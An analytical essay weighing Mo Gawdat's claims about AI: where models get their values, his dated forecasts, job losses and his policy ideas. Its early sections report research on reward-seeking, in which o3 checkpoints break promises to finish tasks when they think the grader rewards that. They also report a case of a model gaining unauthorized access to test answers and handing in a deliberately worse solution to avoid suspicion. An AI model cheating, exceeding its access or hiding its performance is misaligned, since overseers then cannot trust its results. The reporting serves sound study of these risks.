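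In the study by Tice and colleagues, the effect of training a model early on stories about good AI lasted, but post-training mostly covered other dangers, such as harmful requests from users, and so did little to contradict the stories. In the trading game, a tiny number of late examples contradicted the early training and overrode it. Outsiders know little about companies' own methods, which may hold up better, as Baines and colleagues acknowledge. But if the results apply to those methods too, the people who choose the final examples have far more power over a model's values than the millions who wrote the text used in its early training.

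### Learning to please the grader

Even the developers can teach a model something they did not intend. Reinforcement learning trains a model to get high scores, which it can do either by doing what its developers want or by working out what the grader will reward. Both usually lead to the same answer, so developers can't tell from the scores which one the model has learned.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated the two by changing what a model believed. They took copies of OpenAI's o3 from different points in one training run, before any safety training. Some copies read invented documents claiming that the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost and that OpenAI's leadership valued honesty. Others read the reverse. Each copy then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish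 a programming task.

A late copy broke the promise 87 percent of the time if it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 9 percent of the time if it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an early copy, the figures were 40 and 24 percent, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points over the training run. A late copy that believed the grader rewarded honesty would look honest to anyone who tested it, but it would lose most of that honesty if it came to believe the grader rewarded something else.

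These models were unfinished, and the trend was stronger on some tests than on others. Safety training might have reduced the problem, though Højmark and colleagues doubt that it reliably would, because a model that pursues only a high score can also learn what a safety grader rewards. Gawdat's comparison to a child copying its parents doesn't account for this, because rewarding a model for finishing a task is enough to teach it to break promises, even if nobody sets that example.

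### Have abler models become better?

If great intelligence leads to ethical behavior, as Gawdat argues, newer models should need less supervision than older ones. The record so far gives little support for this. Højmark and colleagues cite a case from Anthropic's account of Claude Mythos, in which a model gained unauthorized access to the correct answers for a test. It then hid its cheating more carefully than a less able model could have, by handing in a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks."

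Anthropic has also raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings, from "very low" in its first risk report to "low" in its second, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's summary of the second report. The rating covers what models can do as well as what they are inclined to do, so the increase doesn't show that their values got worse, but any improvement in their values was not enough to offset the added risk.

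Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) first argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities". *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), by outside evaluators at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". The review was light and relied on Anthropic's report alone, and it doesn't show that the models have bad values. But limited ability will become a weaker reason for reassurance as models improve, whereas Gawdat expects growing ability to make us safer.

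Gawdat's claim is partly right. AI takes much of its character from human writing, including stories about AI, and bad examples in training can affect a model's behavior more broadly. But a few companies choose the writing a model learns from, the examples used in the last stage of training, and the behavior that gets rewarded. Ordinary people have influence mainly where a company gives it to them. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans to suggest and vote on principles for a chatbot, and Anthropic trained an experimental model on the result. Those people probably shaped that model's values more by taking part than they could have by being polite to it.

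## What has Gawdat predicted, and how have the predictions fared?

Gawdat has put dates on his warnings since 2021, and several of those dates have now passed. In October 2021 he told RNZ, New Zealand's public radio, that a machine would be the smartest being on the planet in eight years and people would be "the apes" (*Former Google executive warns about AI's threat to mankind*, 2021). Pi Capital's *The Future of Artificial Intelligence and How You Can Save Our World* (2021), which announced a talk he gave that December, gave 2029 as the date for general intelligence and 2049 for machines "a billion times smarter" than the smartest human. Most of his later forecasts come from two long interviews with Steven Bartlett, in June 2023 and August 2025, and from his Barcelona talk in September 2026.

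| Date | Forecast | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | AI is the smartest being on Earth by 2029 | Open, but far more plausible than in 2021 |
| 2021 | AI is a billion times smarter than people by 2049 (2045 in the 2023 version) | Nobody can score it, because intelligence has no unit |
| June 2023 | AI redefines the world in 2025 and 2026 | True of mathematics and programming, not of most people's lives |
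| June 2023 | A successor to GPT-4 has an IQ of 1,600, perhaps within months | Wrong: GPT-5 took 26 months, and the score has no meaning |
| June 2023 | AI causes Covid-style furlough within a year | Wrong |
| June 2023 | AI finds things no human has found "very soon" | Right |
| June 2023 | Mass job losses begin in one to seven years | Not yet; the period runs to 2030 |
| August 2025 | AGI arrives by 2026 at the latest | Depends on the definition |
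| August 2025 | The idea that AI will create new jobs is "100% crap" | Wrong as stated |
| August 2025 | A clear slide into dystopia starts in 2027 | Not yet due |
| June 2026 | 30 percent of jobs are gone by 2027 | Very unlikely |
| September 2026 | The world is unrecognizable by the end of 2027 | Not yet due |

The 30 percent figure comes from a podcast episode's description, which may be blunter than what Gawdat said, because podcasters write descriptions to attract listeners. In August 2025 he had used the same number only in a thought experiment, asking Bartlett to imagine America with 30 percent unemployment. Thirty percent of US jobs would be nearly 50 million.

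His dates for AGI are inconsistent. In The Singju Post's transcript of the August 2025 interview, he first recalls having predicted 2027 and moves the date up to 2026. Later he says he has always expected AGI in 2025 or 2026, and then that "my AGI has already happened", because AI is better than he is at everything he can do. If AGI only means AI that outperforms Gawdat, he may well be right, but then he is no longer making a forecast.

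### A billion times smarter

A billionfold increase is about 30 doublings. Gawdat did not expect AI to overtake people until 2029, so the doublings would have to fit into the 20 years from then to 2049, at one every eight months. When he moved the end date to 2045 on the Diary of a CEO in 2023, that interval fell to a little over six months. If the doublings are counted from 2021 instead, one every 11 months would be enough to reach a billion by 2049.

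He also said in that interview that GPT-4 was ten times smarter than GPT-3.5, after only a few months. GPT-4 came out four months after ChatGPT. If AI had kept getting ten times smarter every four months, nine such steps would have made it a billion times smarter by the spring of 2026, almost 20 years ahead of his forecast.

Nobody can check these calculations because intelligence has no agreed unit. Test scores don't work as one, because a model that cuts its error rate from 2 percent to 1 percent is twice as good if you count wrong answers but only about 1 percent better if you count right ones. Researchers can measure how long a task a model can finish or how much it costs to run, but these measures change at different rates.

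In a 2025 interview, Gawdat supposed that within three years a person could "borrow" 4,000 IQ points from AI. He concluded that if everyone did, a natural difference of 30 points between two people would stop mattering and everyone would be equal. This holds only if everyone can borrow the same amount, but earlier in the interview he had said that whoever owns the AI platforms would make all the money and keep all the power.

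### What he saw early

In 2021, a year before ChatGPT was released, Gawdat told RNZ that people talked about Covid, football and politics while "the world as we know it is about to end". Philosophers and AI researchers had been debating the danger for years, but he was right that the wider public had hardly noticed.

Some experts thought Gawdat was exaggerating. Lifewire's *Artificial Intelligence Isn't Taking Over Anytime Soon, Right?* quoted Sean O'Brien, a visiting fellow at Yale Law School's Information Society Project, who called AI "woefully inadequate in many domains" and dependent on big data and human surveillance. He also said it wasn't close to matching human intelligence. This was a fair description of the systems of 2021, but it didn't address a forecast about 2029, and Gawdat's guess about the direction has held up much better. O'Brien's other point, that AI's effects depend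 on how people use it, is close to what Gawdat was saying by 2023.

Gawdat's best forecast was that AI would make new discoveries. He said in 2023 that ChatGPT could only recombine what people had already written, but that such systems would very soon "come up with things we've never found out." That December, Google DeepMind reported that FunSearch, a program built around a language model, had improved on the best known solutions to a puzzle in combinatorics. Much bigger results followed in 2026. In *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, Sophie Huiberts (2026) describes how OpenAI released AI solutions to what she calls the two big open problems in optimization.

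He is less reliable on details. In 2025 he told Bartlett that AI had begun to improve itself. His example was AlphaEvolve, a Google system that searches for better algorithms, which he said had made Google's AI infrastructure about 8 percent better, though he warned that he didn't remember the exact figure. Google had announced that AlphaEvolve recovered 0.7 percent of the company's computing resources and cut the training time of its Gemini models by 1 percent. Even these small gains support his broader point that no company can refuse to let AI build the next AI once a rival does.

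### Are the jobs disappearing?

When Bartlett suggested in 2025 that technology would create new jobs, Gawdat called this "absolute crap", then said he wasn't sure about anything, and then called it "100% crap". Burleigh (2025), in *AI is gutting workforces*, reported Gawdat's warning that chief executives who celebrate cutting staff don't see that AI will replace them too. Gawdat took this point from the physicist Max Tegmark, who laughed about it when Gawdat interviewed him.

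The American economy doesn't yet look like this. HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026) gives an unemployment rate of 4.0 percent for November 2026, although hiring had stalled. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) reports that the bank Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, while American employers normally lay off or dismiss more than 1.5 million people a month. The count may include cuts that companies would have made anyway, and it leaves out junior jobs that companies have stopped filling.

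Goldman also estimates that construction work tied to data centers is 319,000 jobs above trend, so AI has created some jobs. Many of them will end when the buildings are finished, and they do little to help a laid-off graphic designer. Gawdat was largely right about which occupations AI would hurt. He listed developers, graphic designers, online marketers, assistants and call-center agents, and Goldman sees AI weighing on marketing, graphic design, customer service and parts of tech.

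Call centers are Gawdat's strongest case. He imagined one cutting its agents by 10 percent, from 2,000 to 1,800, because AI handles the first part of each call, though he admitted that he had made the number up. Revelio Labs (2026), a workforce data firm, found in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* that the number of jobs worldwide was 5.3 percent below its December 2023 peak. When Bartlett asked whether the other 200 would find new roles, Gawdat said he didn't know what those roles would be. In the middle-income countries that Revelio studied, half of those who moved on found other work in customer service, sales or offices, usually for less pay. So far, the decline has hurt the workers affected, but work has not disappeared.

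By September 2026 Gawdat had partly conceded the point. Βλαχάκης reports that he told his Barcelona audience that jobs were not vanishing the way the headlines said. He said AI had mainly replaced call-center workers, and quite a few companies that tried this rehired people after losing money and customers. He attributed the delay to the public still waiting for easy ways to use what AI can already do, which leaves insiders about a year ahead of everyone else. He compared this to personal computers, which he said became popular only when Windows and the Mac replaced typed commands. He expects teams of up to 1,000 AI agents, working on one problem for days or weeks, to close the gap by the end of 2027.

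Windows could spread quickly because one person could start using it alone. A company that uses AI to deal with its customers has to redesign the work, decide who is responsible for mistakes and win back any customers it loses. This may well take longer than a year, however good the models are.

### Could new work replace the old?

Bartlett's main objection came from the history of coal. More efficient steam engines needed less coal for each job, but people found so many more uses for them that Britain burned more coal than before. Economists call this the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who described it in 1865. Bartlett suggested that if AI makes software cheap, people will want far more of it.

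Gawdat challenged Bartlett to name one job that AI or a robot couldn't do. Bartlett named his girlfriend's business, which takes women on breathwork retreats, and predicted that demand for human company would grow. Gawdat agreed but asked who her customers were. They were people with salaries, such as accountants, who couldn't pay for a retreat if AI took their jobs.

This is a good reply to the idea that everyone can move into personal services, but it leaves out where the money goes. When AI does the accounts for less, the savings go to the accountants' clients as lower prices or to the owners as profits. If the clients get them, they have more to spend on retreats. If a few owners get nearly all of them, Gawdat's fear is reasonable. His argument depends on how society shares the gains, and he acknowledges this when he calls the capitalist mindset the only barrier to utopia.

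His challenge to name a job proves less, because people have always been bad at naming future jobs. In *New Frontiers*, the economist David Autor and colleagues (2024) found that most Americans now work in job specialties that appeared after 1940. But they also found that automation has reduced demand for labor more strongly in the last four decades than before, with no matching rise in the technologies that increase it. Gawdat thinks new jobs will stop replacing old ones altogether. He argues that people moved into offices when machines replaced muscle, but that AI replaces the mind and leaves them nowhere to go. He expects plumbers to keep their jobs for another five to ten years, because robots are less advanced than chatbots and factories will need time to build enough robots.

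Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, accepts part of this. In a June 2025 essay that Bartlett read aloud, Altman expected whole classes of jobs to go away, but thought people would find new things to do and want, as they did after the Industrial Revolution. He added that we are "hardwired to care about other people" and don't care much about machines. Gawdat agreed that the world would get richer and asked how it would distribute the wealth. He was harsher about the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis and some of their mutual friends, who had assured him that resilient Americans would start businesses. He asked whether they really expected this of a replaced truck driver or a single mother with three jobs.

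### Three people instead of 350

Gawdat's favorite evidence about jobs is his own start-up, the matchmaking service Emma.love. In 2025 he said that he was building it with two colleagues and a lot of AIs, and that it would once have needed 350 developers. In Barcelona a year later, he said it would have taken 400 engineers four years if he had started in 2022. AI now does the jobs of marketing chief and chief of staff. When he messages his engineer in the morning about a new feature, the feature is often online before he gets a reply.

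Even if the estimate is right, AI did not eliminate 400 jobs. Employing 400 engineers for four years, at a modest $100,000 a year each, would have cost $160 million, and Gawdat valued the company at $100 million. No sensible investor would have funded that, so without AI there would probably have been no Emma.love and no jobs. Gawdat comes close to saying this himself when he tells Bartlett that he is building it "because we can".

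The example shows how much a small team can now produce, which could raise or lower employment. An established dating company with hundreds of developers might copy Gawdat and dismiss most of them. Thousands of people who could never have afforded a start-up might also each found one and hire two colleagues. This second possibility is Bartlett's point about coal, and Gawdat's own company is an example.

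### Why disorder comes before abundance

In 2023 Gawdat expected "very unfamiliar territory" until the end of the 2040s, with machines making things better at some point in that decade. By 2025 he thought a bad period was certain but would be shorter, which he counted "exactly as 12 to 15 years". He saw signs of it in 2024 and expected more in 2026 and a clear slip in 2027. That puts the end between 2037 and 2042, depending on whether the count starts with the 2025 interview or the 2027 slip. Gizmodo's *The World Will Enter a 15-Year AI Dystopia in 2027* noted that he blames human "stupidity", not robots.

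He calls the changes "FACE RIPS", an acronym for freedom, accountability, human connection and equality, economics, reality, innovation and business, and power. Changes in power cause many of the others. AI concentrates power in a few companies and governments, but cheap technology also spreads it, as when Yemen's Houthis use a $3,000 drone against a warship worth hundreds of millions. Gawdat expects the powerful to feel threatened from all sides and to respond with surveillance and forced obedience, taking away everyone else's freedom. He also expects people without jobs to depend on a basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone. He fears that the rich will see them as a cost and pay them less and less, as in the film *Elysium*, where the elite have left Earth to the poor.

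Gawdat sees the rivalry that caused the trouble as the way out of it. If China lets AI command its weapons, America must do the same or be too slow. Leaders who want to keep power will therefore hand over one important decision after another until AI is in charge. He expects AI to then refuse stupid orders, such as reducing humanity from seven billion people to one billion. With robots doing the work and energy almost free, goods will cost next to nothing, and people will be able to pick up an iPhone the way their ancestors picked berries.

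The handover is plausible, but the refusal doesn't follow from it. A leader who delegates in order to beat a rival will choose the AI that wins and obeys, and will get rid of one that argues. Competition alone would favor ruthless machines, so Gawdat's argument needs his fourth inevitable, the idea that a very intelligent being prefers abundance. His route to safety also depends on a handover like the one he warned about in 2023, when he said that merely knowing an enemy had handed its nuclear arsenal to a machine might trigger a war.

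The forecast is also hard to test. Wars, surveillance and unaccountable leaders existed long before 2024, so almost any bad news in 2027 will seem to confirm it. A fairer test would be whether AI causes freedom and living standards to fall in many countries at once.

### "Most existential", at zero percent

Gawdat opened the 2023 interview by calling AI "the most existential debate and challenge humanity will ever face". Later he put the chance of killer robots hunting people in the streets at zero. He also saw zero chance, for at least the next 50 to 100 years, that an AI would destroy us by accident or clear us away as pests.

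Part of the contradiction comes from how he uses the word. He often means the end of a way of life, "game over" for jobs and truth as we know them, and he thinks people armed with AI could do terrible harm. He gives the zeros because he thinks people will do the damage before machines can, but that would lower the risk from machines without making it zero. The chance that machines wipe us out is the chance that people haven't already done so, multiplied by the chance that machines then would. If there is a 40 percent chance that people destroy themselves first, and otherwise a 5 percent chance that machines destroy them, the risk from machines is 60 percent of 5 percent, or 3 percent. It is zero only if people are certain to destroy themselves first, which Gawdat denies, or a superintelligent machine is certain to spare us.

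Gawdat's certainty is odd, because he also says that nobody can predict what happens after the singularity, and he expects machines to be a billion times smarter than us well within those 50 to 100 years. He even described an economic crisis or a natural disaster that slowed AI down as a lucky outcome.

### Taxes, protest and waiting to have children

Gawdat's most specific proposal in 2023 was a 98 percent tax on businesses that use AI. He wanted the tax to slow the industry down and to pay for supporting the people AI displaces or for research on keeping AI safe. Later in the same conversation, he lowered the rate to "70, 80" percent, compared with 17 percent for a company that makes soap.

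Bartlett objected that if Britain imposed such a tax, the developers and the profits would go elsewhere. "I'll go to Dubai then," he said, and Gawdat answered, "Yeah, you're right. Did I ever say we have an answer to this?" But Gawdat added that countries without the tax would eventually run short of money, because the gains would go to businesses and not to people. He also expected companies to rename their AI to avoid paying. Governments can sometimes agree on a minimum tax, as more than 130 countries did for corporations in 2021, but they set that rate at only 15 percent.

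The same objection came up in 2025, when Gawdat imagined everyone keeping their jobs and working ten hours a week while AI did most of the work. Bartlett replied that the most brutal country would outcompete the rest. Gawdat pointed to the treaty against spreading nuclear weapons and to CERN, the European physics laboratory where many countries share one machine. He wants a CERN for AI, perhaps in Abu Dhabi or Saudi Arabia. The treaty and CERN are real examples of cooperation, but AI gives a country an advantage over its neighbors that a particle accelerator does not.

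Gawdat thought in 2023 that a basic income was "much closer than people think". Two years later he suggested paying for such things out of the $2.71 trillion the world spent on its militaries in 2024. He claimed that 10 to 12 percent of it would buy free health care for everyone on Earth. That comes to about $40 per person per year, which would pay for vaccines and basic medicines but not hospitals. He also described a cheaper and stranger version of basic income, in which recipients spend 23 hours a day sedated in a small room, living other lives through a headset. He found it "creepy", but later called it the most humane way to handle basic income, provided nobody was forced into it.

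In 2023, Gawdat wanted people to protest in the streets so that governments would put the public's interests first. He also told developers to leave unethical projects, since a skilled AI developer "will not run out of a job". That was sound advice at the time, but by 2025 he was warning that as many as half of all software developers might lose their jobs.

He also suggested that people without children "wait a couple of years", until there was more certainty, citing climate change, the economy and world politics as well as AI. That period ended in the summer of 2025, when he returned to the podcast and predicted at least 12 years of dystopia.
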